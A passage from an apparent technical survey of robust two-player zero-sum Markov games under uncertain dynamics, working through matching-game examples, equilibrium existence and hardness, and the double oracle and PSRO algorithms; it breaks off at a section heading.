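Now suppose player 2 commits to q first. If player 1 answers with p = 1−q, the two kernels give the same payoff, 1.2q(1−q). Moving p away from 1−q by d changes the average payoff by at most 0.6|2q−1|d and loses 0.4d through the last term. For q between 1/6 and 5/6, this loss is at least as large as any gain, so p = 1−q is a best response. Player 1 then earns from 1/6, at either end of the range, up to 0.3, at q = 1/2. For q outside the range, player 1 does best by always picking the number that player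 2 favours. This earns 0.2 times the larger of q and 1−q, which is more than 1/6. So player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/6, but no lower.

The game has no saddle point, because that would require the two numbers to be equal, and 0.1 is less than 1/6. The gap arises because mixing can hurt player 2. When player 1 flips a fair coin, player 2 can hold player 1 to 0.1 by always picking 1 or by always picking 2. In an ordinary zero-sum game, any mixture of these two best responses would also be a best response, but here player 1's robust value rises to 0.3 if player 2 flips a fair coin too. Player 2 must mix to be unpredictable, but mixing makes Nature less effective, because neither kernel spoils both kinds of match.

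The conflict disappears if player 2 and Nature both see a coin toss that player 1 cannot see. On heads, player 2 picks 1 and Nature uses K2, and on tails, player 2 picks 2 and Nature uses K1. Player 1 then earns 0.1 with either number. In effect, player 2 and Nature act as one opponent with four actions, one for each combination of a number and a kernel. This makes the game an ordinary zero-sum table, so it has a value, which is 0.1.

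The shared coin lets player 2 hold player 1 to 0.1 instead of 1/6. The most player 1 can guarantee is 0.1 with or without the shared coin, and it does so by flipping its own fair coin. The missing saddle point is therefore harmless if player 1 wants only a high guaranteed level and computes it directly. The danger is in solving the problem from player 2's side and treating the answer, 1/6, as a level player 1 can guarantee.

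In this game, player 1's guaranteed level is 0.1 for both {K1, K2} and the larger rectangular set. The levels are equal because, once player 2 has chosen a number, only one kind of match is possible, and Nature can spoil it under either set. In other games, enlarging a set until it is rectangular can lower the guaranteed level.

Roch and Wang attribute the missing equilibrium in their original version of this example to the game's long-run behaviour, in which Nature can abruptly change the set of states where play ends up. But the calculation above gives the same result for a two-step game, and the payoffs vary continuously with p and q. The combination of a shared payoff and a non-rectangular uncertainty set rules out an equilibrium. Their general claim, that a robust game with average reward may have no stationary equilibrium, does not depend on the example. As they note, ordinary average-reward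 games can lack a stationary equilibrium, and any ordinary game is a robust game whose uncertainty set has one member.

### When each player fears its own kernel

In the player-specific game, the two robust values add up to the lowest return J over the kernels in the set minus the highest return. This sum is never positive, and it is zero only if all kernels in the set give the same return.

The two players, otherwise opposed, therefore both want to play in a way that makes the kernel irrelevant. Because they share this interest, the game is no longer zero-sum, even though the rewards still sum to zero.

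Roch and Wang describe two guarantees that hold against every opponent and kernel: player 1 can secure a certain return, and player 2 can cap the expected loss. With a single known kernel, the two numbers coincide. In the matching game, player 1 can secure 0.1. The most that player 2 can lose is the larger of q and 1−q, because player 1 may always pick player 2's more likely number and the match may be certain to succeed, so the lowest cap is 0.5. Roch and Wang's statement that zero-sum robust games have no saddle-point structure to exploit refers to the player-specific game, so it does not conflict with the saddle point that Lu and colleagues prove for the shared-payoff game.

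Robust equilibria still exist under mild conditions. For a finite horizon and rectangular sets, one can again work backwards, now with a separate payoff table for each player. Each player's entries are calculated using the distributions that are worst for that player. Together the two tables form an ordinary finite game that need not be zero-sum, and Nash's theorem guarantees that it has an equilibrium in mixed actions. If the players use such an equilibrium in each state and at each step, neither can gain by changing a single step. By the one-step test for robust best responses, neither can gain from a longer deviation either.

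*Roping in Uncertainty* extends the existence result to s-rectangular sets. A player's robust payoff is then no longer an average of table entries, so existence follows from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem rather than directly from Nash's theorem. Kakutani's theorem gives a pair of mutual best responses if each player always has a best response, mixtures of best responses are also best responses, and best responses to a converging sequence of opponent policies can only converge to best responses to its limit. The condition on mixtures holds in a single state because robust payoffs are concave there, meaning that a mixture of two actions is worth at least the average of their separate payoffs. Player 1's robust payoff is a minimum of functions that are linear in player 1's own mixed action, and player 2's is minus a maximum of linear functions, so both are concave. In the shared-payoff game,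 player 2's payoff is minus a minimum, which is convex, and this is why player 2's fair coin did worse than either number alone.

For discounted games, Kardeş and colleagues proved existence with a fixed-point argument on stationary policies. Roch and Wang explain that this proof relies on the discounted Bellman equation having exactly one solution, a property that the average-reward equation lacks. They prove existence for average rewards in irreducible games, where play can get from any state to any other under all policies and kernels. They extend the result to weakly communicating games, which may also have states that play leaves for good. The matching game belongs to neither class, since it ends in G or B and never moves between them, but its payoffs are simple enough that we can work out the equilibria by hand.

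### A whole range of equilibria in the matching game

Return to the set {K1, K2}, and let player 2 fear the kernel that makes matches most profitable for player 1. The robust values are

- for player 1: 0.6[pq + (1−p)(1−q)] − 0.4|p+q−1|
- for player 2: −0.6[pq + (1−p)(1−q)] − 0.4|p+q−1|

The players have opposing interests in the first term, but for the second term both want p+q to equal 1, because then the two kernels give the same payoff.

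For q between 1/6 and 5/6, player 1's best response is p = 1−q, as shown above. Player 2 faces the same trade-off, since moving q away from 1−p by d gains at most 0.6|2p−1|d and loses 0.4d. So if p is between 1/6 and 5/6, q = 1−p is a best response for player 2, and every pair (p, 1−p) in this range is a robust equilibrium. There are no others, because if p is below 1/6, for example, player 2 always picks 1, and player 1 would then switch to always picking 1 too.

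At each of these equilibria, player 1 expects to win 1.2p(1−p) and player 2 expects to lose the same amount. The table compares this amount with what each policy guarantees against all opponents and both kernels.

| p | q | Expected payoff to player 1 in equilibrium | Player 1's guaranteed level | Most that player 2 can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 5/6 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
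| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.252 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.833 |

Equilibrium payoffs range from 1/6 to 0.3, so the game has no single value. Player 1 prefers the equilibrium in the middle and player 2 prefers those at the ends.

Policies from different equilibria also may not form an equilibrium when combined. Suppose player 1 follows the equilibrium (0.5, 0.5) and player 2 follows (0.3, 0.7). Then p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, which gives 0.38 under K1 and 0.22 under K2. Player 1's robust value is 0.22, and switching to p = 0.3 would raise it to 0.252. Player 2's worst-case loss is 0.38, and switching to q = 0.5 would reduce it to 0.3. In an ordinary zero-sum game, combining the players' policies from two different equilibria always gives another equilibrium.

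Equilibrium policies also fail to guarantee their equilibrium payoffs, because a robust equilibrium protects against uncertain dynamics but not against an opponent who deviates from it. If both players toss fair coins, player 1 gets 0.3 whichever kernel holds. If player 2 instead always picks 1 and K2 holds, player 1's fair coin yields only 0.1. At the ends of the range, the guarantee falls to one fifth of the equilibrium payoff.

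### Rectangular sets do not prevent this

In the rectangular version of the matching game, the player-specific equilibrium is unique. Player 1's worst case is K4 and player 2's is K3, so player 1's robust value is 0.2 times the probability of a match, and player 2's is minus that probability. The players' preferences remain exactly opposed, and in equilibrium each player chooses between two actions with equal probability. Player 1's robust value is then 0.1 and player 2's is −0.5.

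That outcome depends on the numbers. Let the probability of reaching G after actions a and b range from m(a,b) − w(a,b) to m(a,b) + w(a,b). Player 1's table of worst-case payoffs then has entries m − w, and player 2's has entries −m − w. The players have opposite interests in the midpoint m, but both prefer a smaller half-width w, so they share an interest in avoiding uncertain action pairs.

If the half-widths differ enough, the players' common interest outweighs their conflict. Suppose that a match now leads to G with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and a mismatch with any probability at all. Player 1 prefers to match, since 0.4 is better than 0, and so does player 2, since a loss of 0.5 is better than a loss of 1. The players therefore face a pure coordination problem, even though their rewards are opposed. Both always picking 1 is a robust equilibrium, and so is both always picking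 2, with robust values of 0.4 and −0.5. Both tossing fair coins is a third equilibrium, with values of 0.2 and −0.75. Always picking 1 guarantees player 1 only 0, because player 2 may pick 2, whereas the fair coin guarantees 0.2. So a rectangular set can also give several equilibrium values, equilibrium policies that are not interchangeable, and equilibrium payoffs that player 1 cannot guarantee.

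### How hard it is to find a robust equilibrium

Any two-player game can be split into a part where the players' interests are opposed and a part where they coincide. It can therefore be written in the form of a zero-sum robust game by choosing m and w suitably.

We can turn any table that pays A(a,b) to player 1 and B(a,b) to player 2 into a robust zero-sum Markov game with two states and two steps. We first rescale and shift each player's payoffs so that A lies between 0 and 1/2 and B between −1 and −1/2, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. Play starts in the bad state, which pays nothing, and the good state pays 1. The action pair (a,b) leads to the good state with any probability from A(a,b) to −B(a,b). Player 1's worst case is the lowest probability, which gives an expected payoff of A(a,b). Player 2's worst case is the highest probability, which gives an expected payoff of B(a,b).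 The robust equilibria at the first step are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria of the original table, so an algorithm that finds these robust equilibria also finds the table's Nash equilibria.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player table is PPAD-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class PPAD. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers doubt that one exists. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In the standard example, a directed graph too large to write out has at most one edge coming into each node and one going out. Given a node where a path begins, the task is to find another node where a path begins or ends. One must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps.

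*Roping in Uncertainty* proves this hardness result for zero-sum robust games with rectangular sets. One state and one step are enough for hardness when only the rewards are uncertain, and two of each when only the transitions are. The proof for uncertain rewards uses reward errors that make the worst-case payoffs A for player 1 and B for player 2, much as the intervals above do.

These hardness results apply to the player-specific game and the class of all rectangular sets. It remains easy to compute a robust best response to a known opponent, or to solve the shared-payoff game with intervals or total-variation balls. The difficulty is in making two separate worst cases consistent with each other. Because hardness describes the worst instances of a class, a restricted family of sets may still be easy.

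### Sets that keep the equilibrium easy to compute

Contamination sets are one such family. With probability 1−δ the next state follows the nominal model, and with probability δ Nature picks it freely. Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use these sets because the worst case has a simple formula. If player i has continuation values V_i, the continuation after any action pair is worth

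(1−δ) × (the average of V_i under the nominal model) + δ × (the lowest V_i in any state).

The second term is the same for all actions and all states. Suppose that V_1 and V_2 add up to the same constant c in every state at the next step, as they do after the last step, where both are zero. The rewards cancel, so each pair of entries in the current tables adds up to

(1−δ)c + δ(min V_1 + min V_2),

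which is again a constant. Every table is therefore a zero-sum game apart from a fixed amount, and linear programming solves it. Working backwards, player 1's tables are the same as in the shared-payoff game, so player 1's value in this equilibrium is also the highest guaranteed level.

For example, suppose that in the matching game every match succeeds with probability 0.6 under the nominal model, every mismatch fails, and δ = 0.2. Player 1's robust value is 0.48 times the probability of a match, and player 2's worst-case loss is 0.48 times that probability plus 0.2. The two robust values therefore sum to −0.2 whatever the players do. In equilibrium, both players toss fair coins. This guarantees player 1 a robust value of 0.24 against every opponent, while player 2's worst-case loss is 0.44.

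Jiao and Li also show that an approximate equilibrium of these games can be learned from samples of the nominal model. The number of samples they need grows with the sum of the two players' action counts, rather than with the product as in earlier methods that cover all levels of uncertainty.

*Roping in Uncertainty* identifies another family, for uncertain rewards. In this family, a player's robust payoff is the nominal payoff minus a penalty that depends on both players' mixed actions. The equilibrium is easy to compute if each penalty is the sum of two known, strongly convex functions, one of player 1's mixed action and the other of player 2's. A strongly convex function curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Some sets that bound the overall size of the reward errors produce penalties of this form.

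A simple case shows why the separation helps. Let the half-width of the uncertainty be a sum w₁(a) + w₂(b). Player 1's entries are m(a,b) − w₁(a) − w₂(b). Player 1 has no influence on w₂(b), so changing the sign of that term does not affect player 1's best responses. In the same way, one can change the sign of w₁(a) in player 2's entries. The two players then face the table

m(a,b) − w₁(a) + w₂(b)

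with exactly opposed interests, and linear programming finds an equilibrium.

But an equilibrium that is easy to compute is not necessarily safe. Player 1's guaranteed level depends on the original entries, which contain −w₂(b). In the table above, w₂(b) makes uncertain actions less attractive to player 2, so the equilibrium policy is suited to an opponent who tends to avoid them. An opponent without that caution can push player 1's return below the equilibrium payoff.

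## The double oracle algorithm with adversarial dynamics

Backward induction gives player 1's highest guaranteed level when the uncertainty set is rectangular and the game has few enough states to solve a table in each one. Many games have far too many states. If the set is not rectangular, backward induction lets Nature choose more freely than the set allows. An alternative is to write the whole game as a single table, with a row for each policy of player 1 and a column for each joint choice by player 2 and Nature.

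The obstacle is the size of the table. With 10 states and 3 actions, each player has 59,049 deterministic policies, so the table has about 3.5 billion entries for every kernel in the set. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) sets up a similar table for a single player facing a sample of possible models, where the number of policies also grows exponentially with the number of states. The double oracle algorithm can solve such a game while writing out only a small part of its table.

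### The algorithm and its two bounds

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle algorithm for a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary places hidden sensors. The rows of the payoff table are the robot's routes, and the columns are the sensor placements. Given the probability of each placement, an ordinary shortest-path search quickly finds the robot's best route. A procedure that takes the other side's mixed strategy and returns a best response is called an oracle, and the algorithm uses one for each side.

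In their version the row player minimises a cost. With player 1 maximising a return, as here, the steps are:

1. Start with a short list of rows and a short list of columns, for example one of each.
2. Solve the table restricted to these lists by linear programming. The solution is a mixture x over the listed rows and a mixture y over the listed columns.
3. Among all rows of the full table, find one that earns the most against y. Call its payoff u.
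4. Among all columns of the full table, find one that leaves x with the least. Call this payoff ℓ.
5. If u − ℓ is below a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise add the new row and the new column to the lists and return to step 2.

Each round gives two bounds on the value of the full table. The value is at most u because no row earns more than u against y, and at least ℓ because the mixture x earns at least ℓ against every column. For player 1, ℓ is more useful because it is the payoff that x guarantees. If the algorithm stops early, this guarantee is at most u − ℓ below the best possible.

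The algorithm always terminates. Let v be the value of the restricted table. If the oracles return only strategies that are already on the lists, then u = v, because no listed row yields more than v against y, and x yields v. Similarly, ℓ = v. The bounds are then equal, so x and y are optimal in the full table. In every other round at least one list grows, and at most m + n − 2 strategies can be added in a table with m rows and n columns. In the worst case, the lists grow to include the whole table, and the last round solves it directly.

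McMahan and colleagues expected that most strategies would never be added to the lists, and their experiments support this. On a 54 by 45 grid with 328 possible sensor placements, a direct linear program took 104 seconds, while double oracle took 8.4 seconds over 47 rounds. On a 135 by 113 grid with 92 placements, the linear program took 8,713 seconds and double oracle took 18.3 seconds, although the linear program was also short of memory.

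### Adding Nature to the columns

The robot's adversary controls the costs, and the robot's dynamics are known. In a robust Markov game the dynamics are also uncertain, so each column is a pair (ν, P), where ν is a policy for player 2 and P is a kernel from U. The entry in row π and column (ν, P) is the ordinary return J(π, ν, P).

If player 1 plays π_i with probability x_i, and the pair (ν_j, P_j) has probability y_j, the expected payoff is

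Σ x_i y_j J(π_i, ν_j, P_j), summed over i and j.

This is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. Linear programming and the proof above require only this, so J does not have to be linear in the probabilities that make up a policy or a kernel.

A mixture over pairs lets player 2 and Nature coordinate, as the shared coin toss did in the previous section. The value of the table is therefore the most that player 1 can guarantee against every opponent policy and every kernel. Finding the smallest loss that player 2 can guarantee requires a second run of the algorithm, in which player 2 faces pairs of a player 1 policy and a kernel. Neither run is meant to find an equilibrium of the player-specific game.

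There are two ways to list only player 2's policies as columns and take the worst case over kernels when computing payoffs, and neither works in general.

One can compute each table entry as a separate worst case, min J(π, ν, P) over P. This lets nature choose P after seeing which policy player 1 has drawn. In Grand-Clément's example with two kernels, each action fails under one of them, so a table of the two policies that each repeat a single action contains only zeros. Yet choosing between these policies by a coin toss guarantees 2.37 when γ = 0.9.

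The other way is to mix first and then minimize the expected payoff over P. This gives the correct robust value for a pair of mixtures, but the payoff is no longer linear, since the worst kernel changes with the mixtures. For this reason, the matching game with the set {K1, K2} has no saddle point, so step 2 has no solution once both lists contain both actions.

Linearity would still hold if one kernel were the worst for every pair of policies, as K4 is in the rectangular matching game. The frozen kernel in Grand-Clément's proof is not necessarily the worst for every pair.

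### The matching game, round by round

With {K1, K2} as the uncertainty set, the full table has two rows and four columns. Each column pairs one of player 2's numbers with one of the kernels.

| Player 1 picks | (1, K1) | (1, K2) | (2, K1) | (2, K2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

Suppose the lists start with action 1 for player 1 and the column (1, K1). The run then takes four rounds.

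| Round | Player 1's list | Listed columns | Solution p | Lower bound | Upper bound | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, K1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (2, K1) |
| 2 | 1 | (1, K1), (2, K1) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | action 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | (1, K1), (2, K1) | 1/6 | 1/30 | 1/6 | (1, K2) |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | (1, K1), (2, K1), (1, K2) | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |

In round 3 the only kernel on the list is K1, so the restricted game is the ordinary matching game under K1. Its solution is p = 1/6, with a value of 1/6, and neither player can do better as long as K1 holds. The column oracle finds a better reply only when it tries K2, because (1, K2) cuts the payoff to 0.2 × 1/6 = 1/30.

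Stopping at this point gives a policy that earns 1/6 in the restricted table but guarantees only 1/30, a third of the best possible guarantee. After one more round, the policy is the fair coin and both bounds equal 0.1. The column (2, K2) never enters the list.

The order of events depends on how the oracle breaks ties. In round 1, (2, K2) would have been an equally good answer to action 1. If the oracle returns that column instead, round 3 already finds the fair coin, with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. Because the bounds differ, the run continues and adds (1, K2). The next solution is p = 5/6, whose guaranteed level is only 1/30. Round 5 adds (2, K1) and returns to the fair coin, with both bounds at 0.1. Since a new solution can be less safe than an earlier one, it makes sense to keep the mixture with the highest lower bound.

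### Best responses to a mixture of whole policies

The oracle's problem is easy to solve in the matching game because player 1 decides only once. In a longer game, the mixture y describes an opponent who draws a whole strategy at the start and keeps to it.

Suppose two players each choose 1 or 2, twice, and player 1 earns 1 for each match. One opponent tosses a coin once and then plays either "always 1" or "always 2". Player 1 matches the first choice with probability 1/2 and, having seen it, can always match the second, for an expected payoff of 1.5. Against an opponent who tosses a new coin each time, no policy earns more than 1 in expectation. Both opponents play each number with probability 1/2 at each step if one ignores the past, but the best responses to them differ.

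The existence theorem does not cover an opponent with this kind of memory. After some history of play, the probability that the opponent drew the pair (ν_j, P_j) is proportional to

y_j × the probability of player 2's observed actions under ν_j × the probability of the observed transitions under P_j.

Player 1's best next action depends on these probabilities as well as on the current state. The problem is now a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden variable affects what happens. Here that variable is the pair that the other side drew, which stays the same throughout the game.

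McMahan and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the robot cannot observe the costs that the sensors impose. They note that their problem would otherwise become a POMDP too. A similar assumption is not possible when the dynamics are uncertain, because a player who sees the state also sees evidence about the kernel in every transition.

In Grand-Clément's example, if each kernel has probability 1/2, an oracle that searches only memoryless policies would give an upper bound of 2.37, although player 1 can guarantee 4.29 by using memory. The bound of 2.37 is correct only if every row of the table is a memoryless policy. Similarly, if the column oracle searches only memoryless policies for player 2, the lower bound does not cover an opponent who watches player 1 and adapts.

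McMahan and colleagues can also replace the robot's final mixture of routes with a single policy that randomises in each state and, on average, visits each state and action as often as the mixture does. This works because the dynamics in their problem are known. Visit frequencies depend on the transition kernel, so under uncertain dynamics a memoryless policy that matches the mixture under one kernel may not match it under another.

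### Best responses with a finite horizon

With a horizon of H steps, a best response to a mixture of whole policies exists if deterministic policies can specify an action for every possible history of states and actions. Finitely many states, actions and steps give finitely many histories, and therefore finitely many such policies, so at least one earns the most against y. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, similarly define policies as maps from sequences of observations to actions.

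On the column side, once the mixture x and one of player 2's deterministic policies are fixed, the expected return is a polynomial in the kernel's probabilities, so it is continuous and has a minimum on any compact set U. Player 2 has finitely many deterministic policies, and the smallest of these minima gives a best column. U does not need to be rectangular for this argument.

Restricting the lists to deterministic policies loses no generality. Each record of past play occurs at most once in a game, so Player 1 could draw an action for every record before the game starts. The result would be the same as drawing each action when needed, against any opponent and under any kernel. Mixtures over deterministic policies with memory therefore cover all randomised policies.

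The counting argument fails for discounted games because they last forever, but we can truncate them after n steps. The remaining steps are worth at most γ^n/(1−γ). The lower and upper bounds from solving the truncated game hold for the full game once this amount is added to the upper bound.

These arguments show that each oracle step has an answer, but they do not give a fast way to find it. The number of possible records grows exponentially with the horizon, and Zhang and Sandholm note that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method is very unlikely. The arguments also do not explain why the lists of strategies should stop growing. In a finite table, the lists stop growing because there are finitely many strategies to add, but the number of strategies gives no useful limit on the number of rounds.

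The theorem for memoryless opponents is still useful if player 1 plans to deploy a single memoryless policy instead of a mixture and U is rectangular. Player 2's recursion for the shared-payoff game then gives the policy's exact guaranteed level, regardless of how the policy was found.

### Uncertainty sets with infinitely many kernels

The set {K1, K2} gives a finite table, but intervals and total-variation balls contain infinitely many kernels, so the column list might grow forever.

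Nature sometimes needs only the corners of its sets, as in He and Parker's reduction. Suppose the horizon is finite and Nature chooses a distribution from a polytope separately for each step, state and action pair. A single play of the game uses each distribution at most once, so the expected return is linear in each one when the others are fixed. Nature can therefore move the distributions to corners one at a time without raising player 1's return. Only finitely many kernels consist entirely of corners, so the proof for finite tables applies. Intervals and total-variation balls are polytopes, but Kullback–Leibler balls are not because their boundaries are curved.

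An oracle that checks only the corners of the uncertainty set can miss the worst kernel if Nature does not choose separately at each step. Suppose an uncertain transition occurs twice with the same unknown probability z, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and player 1 earns 1 if both outcomes agree. The expected return is z² + (1−z)², which is 1 at z = 0 and z = 1 but 0.5 at z = 1/2.

For other compact sets, the algorithm reaches any positive tolerance ε after finitely many rounds in a finite-horizon game. Suppose it did not. Player 1 has finitely many deterministic policies, so from some round on the row oracle returns only policies already on the list, and the upper bound equals the restricted value v. Since the bounds remain more than ε apart, the payoff of x is less than v − ε against each new column, but at least v against every listed column.

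The return is continuous in the kernel, so switching between two sufficiently close kernels changes it by less than ε, whatever the policies. Each new kernel must therefore be at least some fixed distance from every kernel already listed with the same policy of player 2. A compact set can contain only finitely many points that far apart, and player 2 has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm must stop. This argument fails if the tolerance is zero, and the bounds may then approach each other without ever becoming equal.

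### The number of rounds

Double oracle often finishes quickly. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are typically enough to reach strong play, even in games too large to enumerate. They also prove that the algorithm takes exponentially long in some small games.

In one of these games, player 1 chooses a string of k bits, one at a time, while player 2 tries to guess each bit. Player 2 wins only by guessing the whole string. The number of states is proportional to k, but an exact equilibrium has to spread probability over all 2^k strings. The algorithm adds at most one policy per player in each round, so it needs exponentially many rounds to find an exact equilibrium. It finds an approximate equilibrium much sooner. After 2t rounds, neither player can gain more than about 1/t by deviating.

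Another game is hard to solve even approximately. Both players choose a number from 0 to 2^k − 1, again by spelling out its bits. The player with the larger number wins 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 2^k − 1. If the largest number on the lists is M, the best response is never more than M + 1, so the largest number rises by at most one each round. From random starting policies, the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to 2^k. The players can't see the state in this game. For a similar game where they can, Zhang and Sandholm still get an exponential bound, but only when the oracle chooses the least helpful of several equally good responses.

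All these examples are also robust games whose uncertainty set contains a single kernel. For a small game with visible states and a rectangular set of intervals, backward induction is the better method because it has to solve only one table per state and step.

Some of the delay comes from choosing new strategies using the restricted payoff table alone. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any rule that picks the next opponent mixture from this table, there is a game with N strategies in which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or does so only after adding every strategy. In some of these games, a rule that uses payoffs from outside the table needs only a few rounds.

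Their method trains several candidate responses and adds the one that would leave the enlarged list least exploitable. With exact oracles, it is still guaranteed to end in finitely many rounds. In their experiments, it approximates equilibria in significantly fewer rounds than earlier methods.

### Learned oracles and the error they introduce

An exact oracle is infeasible in large games, so policy space response oracles (PSRO), introduced by Lanctot and colleagues in 2017, replace it with a learning algorithm. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three changes from double oracle. First, the responses may be approximate, and they usually come from deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. Second, the payoffs in the restricted table come from simulated games. Third, the players may respond to a mixture that is not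 an equilibrium of that table.

The last change is to keep a minimum probability on every listed strategy, as Lanctot and colleagues do. The equilibrium of a short list may put probability on only a few weak strategies, and a response trained only against those may do badly against other strategies. In robust games, the minimum probability makes player 1 train against every kernel found so far, including those with zero probability in the current equilibrium.

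Approximate responses weaken both bounds. Suppose each oracle comes within δ of the best possible payoff. Player 1's oracle reports u, but some other policy may earn up to u + δ against y. The column oracle reports ℓ, but some other pair may hold x down to ℓ − δ. All one can conclude is that

ℓ − δ ≤ value ≤ u + δ.

If the algorithm stops when u − ℓ is at most ε, the true gap may be as large as ε + 2δ.

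A poor oracle for player 1 may cause the run to miss a better policy but does not affect the guarantee for x, whereas a poor column oracle may make that guarantee false. Suppose that in round 3 of the matching game the column oracle searches over player 2's actions but never tries K2. It reports a lower bound of 1/6, equal to the upper bound, so the run stops with an apparently exact solution. The true guaranteed level is 1/30, so δ is 2/15, which is larger than the best level player 1 can guarantee. Computing time spent searching for bad kernels and strong opponents therefore improves safety more than time spent improving player 1's responses.

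Nobody knows δ for a trained neural network. Training can show that a policy is exploitable by finding a response that beats it, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Bighashdel and colleagues note that approximate responses give only a lower bound on how much a player could gain by deviating. They cite the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a result that training has failed to improve with the available computing power. PSRO with equilibrium mixtures converges in finite games if the oracle always has some chance of finding a profitable deviation when one exists, but this does not show that a particular run has gone on long enough.

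Simulation adds sampling error. If the return lies between 0 and 1, the average of 10,000 simulated games has a standard error of at most 0.005, which is small compared with the 0.1 at stake in the matching game but not with a tolerance of 0.001. Simulation also takes time, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the main bottleneck in PSRO's running time. The paper's remedy is to limit the number of strategies kept and remove one when the list is full. In a robust game, removing the only column with a damaging kernel can bring back a fragile policy until the oracle finds that kernel again.

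### Uncertain transitions, hidden types and regret

Several methods apply double oracle to part of this problem. McMahan and colleagues mention a 2001 report by Bagnell, Ng and Schneider that takes a similar approach to theirs, but with hidden dynamics instead of hidden costs. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (Dinh, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) studies repeated play against an adversary who changes the losses while the transitions stay fixed. Part of its bound on the player's regret depends on the number of strategies an equilibrium uses rather than the total number of actions.

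*Restless and Uncertain* (Killian, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lets Nature choose transition probabilities from intervals, as in a robust game, but the planner has no other opponent. The planner oversees many independent processes, such as patients in treatment, and can intervene in only a few at a time. An earlier double oracle method failed to learn good policies with just five processes of two states each, because its network had to handle every combination of states and interventions. Killian and colleagues instead train a separate network for each process, along with one that learns how heavily to penalize use of the limited budget.

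They also measure the worst case by regret rather than return. A policy's regret under a kernel is the best return possible under that kernel minus the policy's own return. Their planner minimises the largest regret because they consider maximising the worst return too conservative.

The two aims can lead to very different policies. In the matching game with {K1, K2}, suppose player 2 picks 1 with probability 0.7. If player 1 picks 1 with probability p, the regret is 0.64(1−p) under K1 and 0.16p under K2. The largest regret is smallest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.128. The robust best response is p = 0.3, which guarantees 0.252, while p = 0.8 guarantees only 0.172. Minimising regret favours action 1 because the wrong action loses 0.64 under K1 but only 0.16 under K2.

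Regret is linear in the two mixtures, so double oracle still works, but Nature's oracle is harder to build because it also needs the best policy under each kernel it considers. Killian and colleagues train two learners together, one to find the best policy for the current kernel and the other to move the kernel to where the planner's regret is largest. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) treats one-shot optimisation problems, where each oracle only has to solve one standard problem and each round gives a lower bound on the smallest achievable regret.

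Aggarwal and How (2026) combine minimax regret with a strategic opponent in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*. In their capture-the-flag game, a Blue team searches a graph for a flag whose position only the Red team knows. Red can adapt its play to the flag's position, so Red and Nature can work together against Blue, much like the pairs (ν, P) above. The uncertainty is about the flag's position, which Aggarwal and How call a type, and not about the transition kernel.

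Blue has a nominal probability for each position, but the true probabilities may be very different. In one example, the nominal probabilities are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the true ones are (0, 0.05, 0.95). Guarding against every shift would make Blue plan for the hardest position, however unlikely it is. Aggarwal and How assume that positions which are rare under the nominal probabilities remain rare, and let Nature redistribute the remaining probability freely. Blue minimises its largest regret over the distributions this allows.

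They prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists if Blue's return is continuous, concave in Blue's strategy and convex in Red's, and if the strategy spaces and the set of distributions meet certain conditions. They compute one using a version of PSRO with learned responses. Linear programming can no longer solve the restricted game, because the optimization problem contains products of the two teams' unknown probabilities. They instead solve an easier convex problem that gives an approximate solution, which adds to the error from the learned oracles. In their experiments, the resulting strategies do substantially better in the worst flag position than strategies that trust the nominal probabilities.

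## What the guarantee covers when the true dynamics differ from the model

Player 1 computes a robust policy from the set U but then plays in a game with one true kernel, P*. If P* belongs to U, then against any policy ν of player 2

J(π, ν, P*) ≥ min J(π, ν, P) over all kernels P in U.

This guarantee holds because the minimum over a set is never larger than the value at any one member, and P* is a member. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, list it as one of the two main benefits of robust training. Minimising both sides over ν gives the version for safe play, in which player 1's return is at least the guaranteed level of π against any opponent.

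The proof does not assume rectangularity, equilibrium or optimality, so every policy has such a guarantee. Optimising the policy only raises the guaranteed value. The guarantee's usefulness depends on its conditions.

The guarantee requires P* to be a single kernel that stays the same throughout the game. This hardly matters for rectangular sets, because the optimal policy secures its robust value even if the kernel changes during play. For other sets, a change can greatly reduce the return. In Grand-Clément's example with two kernels, the player with a memory gets a return of 4.29 only if the kernel stays the same. If the kernel switches after the first visit, the return falls to 0.45, even though the kernel in use is always in the set.

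### When the opponent changes

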